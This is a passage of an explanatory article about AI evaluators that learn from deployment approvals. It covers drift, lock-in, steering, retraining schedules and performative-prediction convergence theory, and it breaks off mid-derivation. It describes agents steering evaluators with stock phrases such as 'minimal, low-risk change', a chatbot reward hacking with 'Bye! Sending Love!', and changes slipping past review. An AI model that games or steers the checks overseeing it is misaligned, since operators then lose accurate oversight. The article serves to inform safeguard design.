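# Evaluators that keep learning from deployment feedback: drift, lock-in and safeguards

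## What a learning evaluator is and three ways it can go wrong

An evaluator is a model that scores or accepts the work of another AI system. Companies that run AI agents, which write code, answer customers or do other tasks with little supervision, need evaluators because no staff could read everything the agents produce. Some evaluators stay fixed after release, while others keep learning from the decisions of a person, the approver, who accepts or rejects pieces of an agent's work. Each decision is added to the data used to build the evaluator's next version.

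The intended standard is what an evaluator's operator wants it to measure, such as whether a code change is correct, secure and easy to maintain. The evaluator receives only recorded approvals, never the standard itself. Some approvals are clicks, and others are inferred by the system from a word of thanks or the lack of any objection. Approvals match the intended standard often enough to make learning from them attractive, but problems arise when the two differ.

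### Kinds of evaluator and how they learn

According to *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026), learned evaluators assess qualities that executable tests cannot easily capture, such as helpfulness or the quality of reasoning. One common kind is the reward model, which gives each output a numerical score that developers then usually train an agent to increase. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta used a million logged chatbot replies to build a reward model called P[Love], which predicts whether a user will add a heart to a reply. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. But it also gave low scores to some proper refusals, since users seldom give refusals a heart, and filtering the training data barely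 helped.

An AI judge is a language model that gives a verdict on a piece of work, using written criteria (a rubric) and sometimes a memory of earlier cases. A permission classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. This classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, then allows or blocks each command that simpler rules have not already settled. Anthropic made it the default on several plans in August 2026, partly because users were approving 97% of permission prompts, many apparently by reflex, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Its instructions are a fixed template with three slots, for trusted surroundings, blocked actions and exceptions. Users change the policy by editing a slot, and their approvals do not alter it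 as they would in a classifier that learns from each one.

An evaluator can learn from approvals through changes to its weights, the numbers inside the model. Atlassian uses a small language model to filter an AI code reviewer's comments, keeping those likely to make a developer change the line in question. When the company extended the reviewer from a few code repositories to all of them, the share of comments followed by such a change fell from about 40% to 33%. Engineers retrained the filter on some 53,000 comments instead of 10,000, and the share returned to about 40%. This is good evidence that retraining restored the filter's ability to predict developers' behaviour, but weaker evidence about the quality of the comments, because a developer may edit a line for some other reason or ignore a correct comment.

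Other systems edit the rubric instead of the weights. The software company Cursor added this ability to its code reviewer, Bugbot, in April 2026 with the release *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*. Zhao explains in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that Bugbot turns downvotes, developers' replies and human reviewers' comments into candidate rules, activates a rule when enough signals support it, and disables it if the signals turn negative. More than 110,000 repositories had enabled the feature, which had produced over 44,000 rules. Users can read and delete these rules, which is harder to do with model weights.

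An evaluator can also learn by storing past cases and consulting the most similar ones. Databricks' *MemAlign* combines this with rubric editing. It turns an expert's comment into a general guideline, keeps the awkward example itself, and lets users remove either later. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) describes a similar method that checks each new rule for conflicts with existing ones before adding it. The paper applies this method only to verdicts that a human expert has corrected.

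Stored decisions can strongly influence a model's new ones. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models 65 borderline requests for refunds, warranty repairs and the like, each shown with three near-copies and their recorded decisions. Changing only those decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate of one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by 39.1 percentage points. Four of the seven models followed the recorded decisions, but the largest Claude and GPT models did not. The researchers had picked requests on which DeepSeek wavered, so the figure is weak evidence about clear cases. Still, an operator who never updates the model's weights may be running a learning evaluator if the model is shown past decisions, and a wrong approval may then affect new decisions as soon as someone files it.

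### The loop

Suppose a company's AI agents propose 10,000 code changes a week. An evaluator scores each change, and the company retrains the evaluator every week on its developers' approvals.

1. An agent writes a change and submits it with a short description.
2. The evaluator gives the change a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of how likely a developer is to approve it.
3. A change that scores above 0.90 merges on its own. The others go to a developer, who accepts or rejects them. In an ordinary week about 6,000 changes clear the bar and 4,000 reach a developer.
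4. The company logs each answer beside the change and its score.
5. At the weekend engineers retrain the evaluator on the log, and on Monday they deploy the new version.

A retraining round is one pass through these steps. The company may also train its agents on the evaluator's scores, in which case both the evaluator and the agents change.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data would have been the same whatever the model predicted. Here they would not. The score decides which changes a developer sees at all, and a developer who sees a high score beside a change may read it less closely. The theory of performative prediction deals with models of this sort, whose deployment alters the data they later learn from. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the influence a simple form. In the notation used from here on, if x is a code change and f(x) its current score,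 then

average approval of x = s(x) + c · f(x).

The term s is the persistent signal, the part of approvals that does not depend on the evaluator's scores (Hardt calls it the stable signal). The number c is the feedback strength, which is how far approvals move when the score moves by one point. Suppose a code change has s = 0.4 and c = 0.5. If the evaluator scores it 0.6, developers approve such changes 70% of the time, and a retrained evaluator will score it 0.7. If the first score had been 0.8, developers would have approved the same code 80% of the time, and retraining would not have changed the score. An evaluator is at a stable point when retraining it on data it helped to produce leaves it unchanged.

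The formula does not require s to equal the intended standard. If developers consistently prefer short changes to long ones, for good reasons or bad, that preference is part of s.

The length of a round varies widely. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports 15 successive versions of a Meta chat model between January 2024 and April 2025, or roughly one a month. Some versions came before launch and some after, and the team tracked them partly with reward models. A system can also update after every answer.

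### Hedwig

Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Hedwig*, built a system of the second sort, a coding agent that adjusts how often it asks its developer for permission. Fixed prohibitions come first, such as never writing to a certain folder. Whatever passes them goes to an online logistic regression, a small statistical model that learns one example at a time. It describes each proposed action by 13 features, among them the size of the edit, how much other code it could affect, earlier approvals and denials, and the agent's own stated confidence. In the standard form of such a model the score is

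p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where x now stands for the list of features, w for their weights and b for a constant. After a decision y, 1 for an approval and 0 for a denial, the weights move by a small multiple of (y − p)x. A surprising answer therefore moves them further than an expected one. Approving an action that the model had scored at 0.30 shifts the weights more than approving one at 0.85.

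The starting weights come from the designers' judgement, and Hedwig keeps a separate set for each repository. An action that scores above 0.90 goes ahead silently and appears only in a summary at the end of the session, so the user may never deliberately respond to it. An action that scores between 0.20 and 0.90 also goes ahead, but Hedwig leaves a line for later inspection. Hedwig stops to ask only when the score is below 0.20. Over time, the same kind of edit can go from needing permission to not needing it.

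Shukla and colleagues tried this on two small programming tasks with 11 write operations in all. They first trained the model on 20 synthetic decisions by an imaginary developer, replayed three times for a total of 60 updates. Hedwig checked in six times after a cautious developer's history and four times after a permissive one's. A separate AI judge, given each developer's preferences, judged four check-ins necessary in the cautious case and none in the permissive one. Hedwig made all four necessary check-ins but also interrupted the cautious developer twice without need. All four of its check-ins with the permissive developer were unnecessary, partly because its design keeps some checks whatever the history.

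This shows that approval history can affect behaviour, but little more. Each condition was run only once, so it is unclear whether a second run would also show a gap of two check-ins. The regression may not explain the whole gap either, because an approval rate of 90% or more also switches on a separate preference for fewer check-ins, and the permissive history had a rate of 95%. The published weight on risky types of change also moved in the opposite direction from what one would expect. Under the paper's sign convention, the cautious history moved it toward automatic approval and the permissive history moved it toward checking. This may be an error in the table or a result of fitting 13 weights to so few decisions.

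A more basic limit is that the researchers fixed the imaginary developers' answers in advance, so those developers could not tire, trust a high score or change their minds. The evaluator learned from approvals but could not affect them, so c is zero by construction. The test therefore cannot show what happens to such a system over months of real use. Shukla and colleagues state that they offer a prototype and have run no user study.

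### Drift, lock-in and steering

An evaluator drifts when its standard shifts over successive updates without a better understanding of the intended standard to justify the shift. In the example of the 10,000 code changes, the evaluator in its first week gives a certain 30-line change, submitted without tests, a score of 0.60. Developers are short of time and approve short changes more readily than long ones, and each Monday's version of the evaluator favors short changes a little more than the last. By week 20 the same change scores 0.85, although nobody in the company has come to believe that tests matter less.

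Lock-in is a state in which the evaluator's mistake prevents the evidence that would correct it from arriving or counting. For example, after an unlucky first month, the evaluator might give 0.95 to changes that catch an error and continue without reporting it. These changes then merge without a developer looking at them, so the log contains no rejections of them. The mistake is even harder to correct if the company logs silence as approval, because a developer who finds and rejects one such change adds only one rejection to several hundred inferred approvals.

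Steering occurs when an agent's outputs change the standard the evaluator later applies, whether or not anything in the agent aims at this. Some of the agents begin their descriptions with "minimal, low-risk change". Developers skim these descriptions and approve the changes more often, and after a few rounds the phrase alone raises the score. Hedwig can be steered this way because one of its 13 features is the agent's own stated confidence. The weight on that feature rose for all three imaginary developers whom Shukla and colleagues constructed, including the cautious one. Anthropic's classifier prevents this because it isn't shown the agent's prose. Steering can also occur when nobody rewards the agent. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) finds that a rubric can take on the standard of the model family it grades if a model from that family revises it, even without optimisation pressure.

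The same evaluator can drift, be locked in and be steered, but these can also happen separately. An evaluator that has always been wrong about cases no developer checks is locked in but has not drifted. The drift toward short changes required only hurried developers, and would have happened even if the agents' style had never varied. Steering may be harmless or even welcome, as when agents write good tests and the evaluator learns from the resulting log to expect them.

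One of these failures can also cause another. The stock phrase raises scores a little each week, and the evaluator's standard for changes that include it drops. Once their scores pass 0.90, developers stop seeing these changes and so stop making the rejections that might have raised the standard again. Steering has then led to drift, which has led to lock-in. The order can also be reversed, because an agent trained on the evaluator's scores can drift furthest without correction on changes that nobody reviews. It matters which of these failures an operator tries to fix, since hiding the descriptions from the evaluator would stop the phrase from influencing scores further but would not by itself get developers to review the changes that now merge unseen.

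### Reward hacking and legitimate learning

Reward hacking is an agent's exploitation of flaws in how an evaluator scores, and it can happen while the evaluator stays fixed. When Han and colleagues trained their chatbot against P[Love] with too much weight on hearts, the chatbot began ending its replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", although P[Love] itself had not changed. If the team had then retrained P[Love] on the hearts those farewells received, the farewells would have changed the evaluator's own standard, and the hacking would have become steering.

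A fixed evaluator can also go stale. *Controllable AI* (2026) distinguishes a stale learned reward from one that an agent exploits. If the company abandons an old encryption library, a code change that uses it becomes wrong, even though the same change was right a week earlier. Statisticians call this concept drift, a change over time in the relation between inputs and correct labels. Adapting to concept drift is legitimate learning, and an evaluator that fails to adapt is stale. Drift as defined above is the opposite fault, in which the evaluator's scores change although the correct answers have not.

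There is a mathematical argument for having an evaluator follow a user's changing preferences. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) considers a user whose preferences switch at most K times. A system that ignores feedback received after it acts can, in the worst case, keep making errors in proportion to how long it is used, whereas one that updates at its first error after each switch makes a number of errors that grows only with K. The proof assumes that the feedback identifies the right action, which is disputed when the feedback is an approval.

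The right action is also not always clear. EvalGen, an earlier study cited in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, found that people's criteria shift as they grade, because they discover what they want partly by looking at examples. If the company's developers now reject changes that they would have accepted in March, the log entries don't show whether they understand the intended standard better or have only lost patience with one verbose agent.

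## Whether the evaluator should learn at all

An operator can run an evaluator in roughly three ways. A frozen evaluator keeps the same weights, rubric and stored cases until someone deliberately replaces it. An evaluator revised at intervals stays frozen between releases, and people compare each new version with the old one before switching. A continuously updated evaluator changes after every answer, as Hedwig does, or so often that nobody examines each version. The weekly retraining of the code-change evaluator counts as revision at intervals if engineers examine each Monday's version before deploying it, and as continuous updating if a script deploys it without review.

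Freezing the evaluator is the simplest choice. The two main reasons to let it keep learning are that people do not fully know their own standard until they have seen the work, and that the work itself changes.

### Criteria that appear during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports the EvalGen study mentioned earlier. EvalGen helps developers build automatic checks for a language model's outputs. It proposes criteria, collects the developer's good or bad ratings of some outputs, and picks the checks that best match those ratings. Nine practitioners tried it on a prompt that extracted the names of well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets.

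Shankar and colleagues called the changes that grading caused in participants' criteria "criteria drift". Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion when they saw a kind of bad output they had not imagined, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for example, began by failing any answer that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Some participants went back and changed earlier grades. One twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grading.

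An evaluator frozen at the start of such a session would have applied rules that its designer abandoned before the session ended. This is a good argument against freezing early but a weaker one for learning indefinitely, because each participant had at most 40 minutes with the tool and the study cannot show whether criteria settle after a week of grading. If designers discover most of their criteria in the first few dozen items, the remedy is to grade more items before release. One participant suggested this, saying everyone should have to look at 20 examples first.

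Criteria drift is also not always an improvement. Moving from "all proper nouns" to "most" may correct a rule that was too strict, or it may lower the standard to what the model could do. Shankar and colleagues had no separate measure of quality to determine which had happened. Only lowering the standard would count as drift in the evaluator's standard, but an evaluator retrained on the new grades would adopt either change.

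People may have to revisit criteria that seemed settled when they evaluate new kinds of data. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a scoring tool that starts from the same finding and builds its rules from examples. Scoring rules must together cover every input, so more varied data brings more edge cases and more criteria that interact. A company whose agents begin writing in a new programming language should expect its developers to discover more criteria, even if nobody has changed their mind about the old code.

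### A control item for the graders

Approvers may also become more lenient or stricter while their criteria stay the same. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, looked for this among 63 researchers at Duke University. Each researcher rated six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea from a recent paper in their field. The team then fitted an AI evaluator to these ratings and had it choose six ideas for a second wave from the same pool of 100 candidates. The second wave came a median of 23 days later and included the same human-written idea. The researchers did not know that one idea would be repeated.

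The ideas chosen by the fitted evaluator scored 0.29 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 than those in the first wave. But the score of a control idea, repeated word for word, rose by 0.44 points. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted each person's change on the control idea from that person's change on the AI ideas, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

These numbers are less firm than the paper's title suggests. The control idea's rise was not statistically significant (P = 0.121), so the researchers as a group may not have become more lenient. The corrected result has a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.45, so a real gain of almost half a point is possible. On average, nearly three of the six AI ideas also appeared in both waves, which would have diluted any improvement. Among the ideas that did not overlap, the raw gain was 0.57 and the corrected gain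 was 0.12, which was also not distinguishable from zero. The study does show that an evaluator can fit last month's ratings closely, as this one did on ideas held out from its training, without clear evidence that it now selects better work.

Zhang and colleagues found no significant change between the two waves in how much weight the researchers gave originality, clarity and the other criteria. If only the general level of the ratings moves, an operator can correct for it with a few repeated items, without teaching the evaluator anything new. Individual ratings were also so noisy that one person's rating of one idea had to move by about 4.4 points out of 10 before the team could confidently call it a real change of view. An evaluator that adjusts after every answer would learn a good deal of that noise unless each adjustment were very small. Pooling many answers before each adjustment would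 average much of it out. Code changes are probably easier to judge than research ideas, so their ratings may be less noisy, and an operator can measure the noise by showing developers the same change twice without telling them.

### Learning from one case to the next

A continuously updated evaluator can adapt quickly when the intended standard changes because it can learn from its first error. The guarantee for switching preferences in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* depends on this speed. There is also some evidence that a judge can improve just by working through cases.

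Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Experienced Judges*, had GPT-4.1 choose the better of two answers to a question about an image. The judge kept a general set of instructions, which it used to write specific instructions for each case. After each verdict it criticised its own work, and after every four cases it rewrote the general instructions using those criticisms. In a selective version that used less compute, the judge decided each case twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and learned only from the cases where the two verdicts disagreed.

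The table shows the share of cases in which the judge chose correctly in both orders, on two benchmarks, and how much text it had to process.

| Method | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | 52.9% | 74.7% | 1.0 |
| Instructions written for each case, no learning | 52.9% | 74.2% | 2.5 |
| Learning from every case | 64.6% | 72.7% | 10.9 |
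| Learning only from inconsistent cases | 64.8% | 80.8% | 3.9 |

Learning from every case helped a great deal on one benchmark and did slightly worse than no learning on the other, at almost eleven times the cost. The selective version improved on both. Some of that advantage is built in, because the selective judge keeps every verdict that was already consistent, so a case it got right in both orders at the start cannot go wrong later. But the design did not guarantee gains of this size, which suggests that an evaluator should be selective about the cases it learns from.

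However, the selection rule misses cases where the judge is wrong in both orders, because its verdicts look consistent and never trigger an update. Jwa and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot find such cases without correct labels. The code-change evaluator that confidently gives 0.95 to changes that hide errors would have the same problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly warns that when models evaluate other models' evaluations, the verdicts can grow more consistent with each other while moving away from human judgment.

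No approver took part in this experiment either. The judge learned from its own criticism, and the benchmark's correct answers did not change. The result is evidence that a capable model can use its existing ability better with practice, but it does not show what happens when the feedback comes from people who are busy or easily impressed.

### Retraining as the agent changes

The other reason to update the evaluator applies when a company trains its agents on the evaluator's scores. The agents then produce work unlike anything in the evaluator's training data, and the scores become less reliable. Past some point the scores keep rising while the work gets worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Updating the evaluator with fresh labels on the agents' latest outputs should help.

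Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made an early prediction of how much. They replaced human graders with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the truth, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then trained a language model against the imitations. If d measures how far training has moved the language model from its starting point (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence), they found that the true score followed

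R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The β term is what eventually drags the true score down. Now suppose the developers cover the same distance in k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each. Every round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and adding up the k rounds gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The benefit of retraining is therefore β · d · log k, so each doubling of the number of rounds, k, would help by the same amount. Gao and colleagues derived this without running the rounds. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and they expected the formula to fail if the rounds became too short. The formula also predicts that retraining won't reduce the part of the problem that α captures, such as the score an agent gains by luck when the reward model is noisy.

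Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training a model on a reward model's scores) on a small language model. In each round, a gold model labelled pairs of new answers to 1,000 instructions, and a new reward model learned from the labels. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the language model had moved far enough from its start, while in the final round it stayed positive at similar distances. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. This levelling-off is consistent with the logarithm in the 2022 formula, but four rounds are too few to confirm the formula.

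Reward models did best when trained on the labels from all rounds together, and worse when trained on only the latest labels or a sample of fixed size. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was the most reliable approach. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's model, it often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, even with a better reward model. An operator who repairs an evaluator may therefore still have agents with habits learned under the old version.

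These results suggest that retraining can help with an evaluator's ignorance of new kinds of work, but they are not evidence about drift, because the gold model never changed and had no access to the reward model's scores. The feedback strength c was zero, as in the Hedwig test, and the persistent signal s was the intended standard by definition, so more labels could only add correct information about that standard. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup omits the gap between the labels and what people actually want, for instance when a labeller picks an answer that only appears to be right. Human approvals have that gap, and they may also move with the score. Whether retraining still settles down with such feedback depends on conditions that the simulations never had to meet, and agents may also learn to exploit each new version of the evaluator.

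The same caution applies to the advice to pool all past labels. Labels from a fixed gold model stay valid, but pooling deployment feedback would keep outdated approvals in the training data, such as those for code that used the abandoned encryption library.

### What a frozen evaluator offers

With a frozen evaluator, a score of 0.85 means the same in September as it did in March. If the agents' average score rises over the summer, either their work has improved or they have learned to exploit the evaluator, but a change in the evaluator can't be the cause. A frozen evaluator also can't learn its approvers' bad habits after release.

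Another claim is that a model trains more steadily against a fixed judge. Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, trained the language model Llama 3 8B on critiques of its own answers. In one run the critiques came from the frozen original model, and in another from the model as it changed during training. They expected the changing judge to make training less stable because its critiques would shift with every update, but they present this as a hypothesis.

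The training loss fell by 0.0059 with the fixed judge and 0.0033 with the moving one. This is weak support for the hypothesis, because each run measured its loss against its own judge's preferences, and a lower loss may only mean that those preferences were easier to learn. The more important test compared each trained model with the original on 1,000 prompts, and a separate AI model picked the winner. The fixed judge's model won 52.0% of the time and the moving judge's 51.3%. Neither result was statistically significant, and chance alone would move such a figure by about 1.6 points. The moving judge also changed only because it was the model being trained, and it received no approvals from anyone. The hypothesis may still be true, but this experiment gives an operator little reason to rely on it.

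The evidence on comparability is better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the answers fixed and replaced only the judge, using four sets of answers that people had already judged. They moved from smaller to larger Qwen3 models and from one MiniMax release to the next. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions, only two showed a reliable gain in accuracy. Both came from replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with the next size up, which raised accuracy on one deliberately difficult set from 46.3% to 61.7%. Replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with the largest raised accuracy even more on that set but did not raise it on another. Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed in accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points, but the newest release changed 14.7% of its verdicts on the difficult set when Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the answers.

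Two versions of a judge can be similarly accurate and still give many different verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three models scored the same research proposals, following a preregistered plan. When the new version replaced the old one, between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Some of this was noise, since a judge's scores also vary when it scores the same proposals twice, but the new versions added between 12 and 35 percentage points to it. One of the three became clearly more lenient, although developers often assume that newer judges are stricter.

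The most troubling case was an update of Mistral Small. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, but its explanations were still sensible and specific, so anyone reading them would have thought it was working. Zhang and Yang recommend first having the new judge score a small set of familiar items, which takes about 200 calls, and choosing a remedy based on what has gone wrong. If all the scores have moved up or down together, the operator can recalibrate them. If the order of the items has changed, no conversion can restore it, and the operator must rescore the old items or keep the old judge. If the new judge can no longer tell items apart, the operator should not use it. The test items have to come from the operator's own field, because the same Mistral update could still tell good from bad on 48 code-review items, though it had become much more lenient.

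None of these judges had been learning from approvals, so the two audits are better evidence about the problems caused by replacing a model than about the effects of a modest weekly retraining. They do support revising an evaluator at intervals rather than continuously, because an operator needs distinct versions to run side by side. They also show that keeping an evaluator frozen takes some effort. If a company keeps its rubric fixed but rents the underlying model, its scores can shift when the vendor updates that model, and a dated version name does not guarantee that the weights stay the same.

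### Choosing between them

How much an evaluator gains from learning depends on how fast the intended standard changes. Suppose that each week the right verdict changes for one in every 1,000 kinds of code change the company sees. An evaluator revised every 13 weeks is on average six and a half weeks out of date, so about 65 of its 10,000 weekly verdicts are stale. Weekly revision would cut that to about 5. It is worth doing if each round introduces fewer new errors than the 60 it removes, which is far from certain when hurried developers supply the labels. If the standard changed ten times faster, the case for weekly revision would be much stronger. If it hardly changed at all, nearly every change in the evaluator would be noise or drift, and the company would do better to freeze it.

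High stakes are a reason for a person to review each change before it takes effect, rather than a reason to freeze the evaluator, because a frozen security check that misses a new kind of attack can be as harmful as one that has learned to be too lenient. For code that handles passwords or payments, this review rules out continuous updating but allows an urgent revision the day after someone discovers a new vulnerability. For a preference about comment style, where a developer loses a few seconds to a mistake, continuous updating is acceptable and probably convenient.

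The decision should rest mainly on whether the company has access to outcomes that do not depend on approval. For example, a code change may fail a test that the agent could not see, cause an outage, or have to be undone a month later. Records of such outcomes are slow to arrive and incomplete, but a developer's mood on the day of the review has little effect on them. With enough of these records, the company can check whether this week's evaluator predicts real problems better than last week's, which makes frequent updating reasonable. Without them, it can only check whether the new version agrees better with the approvals it learned from, which would happen even if the evaluator were drifting.

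For most operators, this suggests revising the evaluator at intervals that depend on how quickly trustworthy outcomes arrive. The company could freeze the security rules unless a named engineer decides to change them, revise the general scoring model each month against records of changes that were later undone, and update formatting preferences daily to match what developers prefer. Where approvals are the only evidence and mistakes are serious, it is safer to freeze the evaluator and pay experts to regrade a sample of its decisions every few months.

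## Whether repeated retraining settles, and where

Developers see the evaluator's scores, unlike those of the gold models in the over-optimisation experiments, so each version of the evaluator changes the data that the next version learns from. The versions might then swing between two evaluators, move steadily toward an extreme, or approach a fixed evaluator, which may still be a poor one.

### Predictions that change their own outcome

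Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because a widely trusted forecast would itself change the economy. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave a partial answer. Applied here, their argument compares the score developers see for one kind of code change with the share of developers who then approve it. Both range from 0 to 1, so if the curve of approval rate against score has no jumps, it must somewhere meet the diagonal on which the two are equal. At that point the score is still correct after developers have reacted to it. The argument proves that such a score exists, but not that weekly retraining would find it.

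Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended the idea to models that score many different items. Write θ for the evaluator's weights. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the data that would result from deploying each possible evaluator. For the coding company, D(θ) is the code changes and approvals that a week with evaluator θ would produce, including any effect on what the agents submit and how developers answer. In the basic theory, the data depend only on the evaluator currently deployed, so the same evaluator would produce the same data in March and in September, whatever the company had deployed in between.

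The theory's name for retraining is repeated risk minimisation:

θ(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ(t)).

The loss measures how badly an evaluator's scores predict the approvals. A stable point is an evaluator that retraining leaves unchanged, because no other evaluator has a lower loss on the data the stable point produces. An evaluator's performative risk is its loss on the data it produces itself, and a performative optimum is an evaluator with the lowest performative risk.

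Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between a stable point and an optimum with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX. Let μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. If the forecast had no influence, the right θ would be 0.1. The stable point is θ = μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.14, where the forecast matches the true probability. The optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25. Its forecasts are too extreme, since they differ from 1/2 by 0.25 while the true probability differs by only 0.175, but they make the coin more predictable. The average squared error is 0.225 at the optimum, against 0.230 at the stable point.

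A model can therefore reduce its performative risk either by fitting the current data better or by moving people toward behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the second route steering. In their sense the model influences people, whereas an agent that steers an evaluator influences the model. Reducing risk through steering does not make a code evaluator better. It would predict approvals perfectly but be useless if its scores persuaded every developer to approve every change.

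An operator can easily check whether an evaluator is stable by refitting it on the data it produced and seeing whether it changes, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Checking for an optimum is harder, because it requires knowing how people would have responded to every other evaluator. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never count against it. In *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, Kabra and Patel (2024) argue that the name "performatively stable" can mislead, because engineers can use other algorithms to reduce the performative risk. Kabra and Patel prefer to speak of fixed points of retraining. They also prove that plain retraining can miss the optimum even when the data respond in simple ways, and that small samples make the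 problem worse.

### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to the evaluator. Their theorem uses three quantities.

- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the evaluator changes. If the weights of two evaluators differ by a distance r, their data differ by at most εr. The distance between two sets of data is the least effort needed to shift one heap of points onto the other (the earth mover's distance).
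- Strong convexity, γ, is a minimum curvature of the loss. The loss is then a bowl without flat parts, with one best evaluator for any given data, and its slope at a distance q from the best evaluator is at least γq.
- Smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss depends on the data. Moving a data point by one unit changes the slope by at most β.

If ε is less than γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

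The proof compares two evaluators, θ and φ, whose weights differ by r. Retraining each on the data its deployment produces gives G(θ) and G(φ). The two sets of data differ by at most εr, so by smoothness the slope of the loss at any point differs between them by at most εβr. G(φ) is the best fit to φ's data, so the slope at G(φ) is zero on φ's data and at most εβr on θ's. By strong convexity, G(φ) therefore lies within εβr/γ of G(θ), the best fit to θ's data. If εβ/γ is 0.5, each round at least halves the distance between any two evaluators, leaving at most about 3% of it after five rounds, so repeated retraining converges to the same evaluator wherever the company starts.

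For each condition, Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining fails without it. If the loss is a straight line rather than a bowl, the best fit is always at one end of the permitted range, and the model can jump between 1 and −1 forever, however weak the feedback. A loss that is not smooth because it has a sharp corner can also cause endless jumps. Their example of strong feedback uses squared loss and an outcome equal to 1 + εθ. At ε = 1, the model rises by 1 every round and has no stable point. Above 1, a stable point exists, but a model that starts anywhere else moves away from it faster and faster.

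An abrupt response breaks the sensitivity condition, however small the average effect. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise, so retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that jumps arise wherever people act on a cutoff, as doctors do when they treat every patient above a certain risk. The coding company has a cutoff at 0.90. Suppose it logs a rejection whenever a merged change later breaks something. One kind of change scores 0.92, merges without a developer reading it and often breaks something, so the next version of the evaluator scores it 0.60. Developers now read these changes and repair them before approving them, so the log fills with approvals and the score returns to 0.92.

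Real evaluators rarely meet the other conditions. The loss of a large neural network is not convex in its weights. Even for a linear model, squared loss is not strongly convex at each data point unless engineers add a penalty (Farina and Perdomo, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, 2026). The theorem also assumes unlimited data. For finite samples, Perdomo and colleagues had to halve the permitted sensitivity, and the number of samples they required grows exponentially with the number of features. An operator can't compute ε, β and γ for a language model to find out whether retraining will settle. But the theorem's comparison carries over, between how strongly the approvals respond to the evaluator and how firmly they determine the next evaluator.

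Convergence does not guarantee a good model either, even by the theory's own measure, performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues bounded the distance between stable points and optima, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that this bound can be too large to be informative. In its counterexample, with β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, each round of retraining multiplies the model's single weight, θ, by 0.75, so the weight converges to 0. The performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0, so retraining converges to the worst available model. This can happen whenever ε is between half the theorem's limit and the limit itself.

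### Following the scores instead of the weights

Hardt gets round the trouble with neural networks by following the scores rather than the weights. The model assumes that the evaluator is flexible enough to fit each kind of code change separately and that data are plentiful. As before, developers approve a change x at an average rate of s(x) + c · f(x). Engineers choose the new score a to minimise squared error plus a penalty on large scores, a standard device called regularisation:

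(a − s(x) − c · f(x))² + d · a².

Here d sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is zero when (1 + d)a = s(x) + c · f(x), so the next evaluator gives

new score = (s + c · f) / (1 + d).

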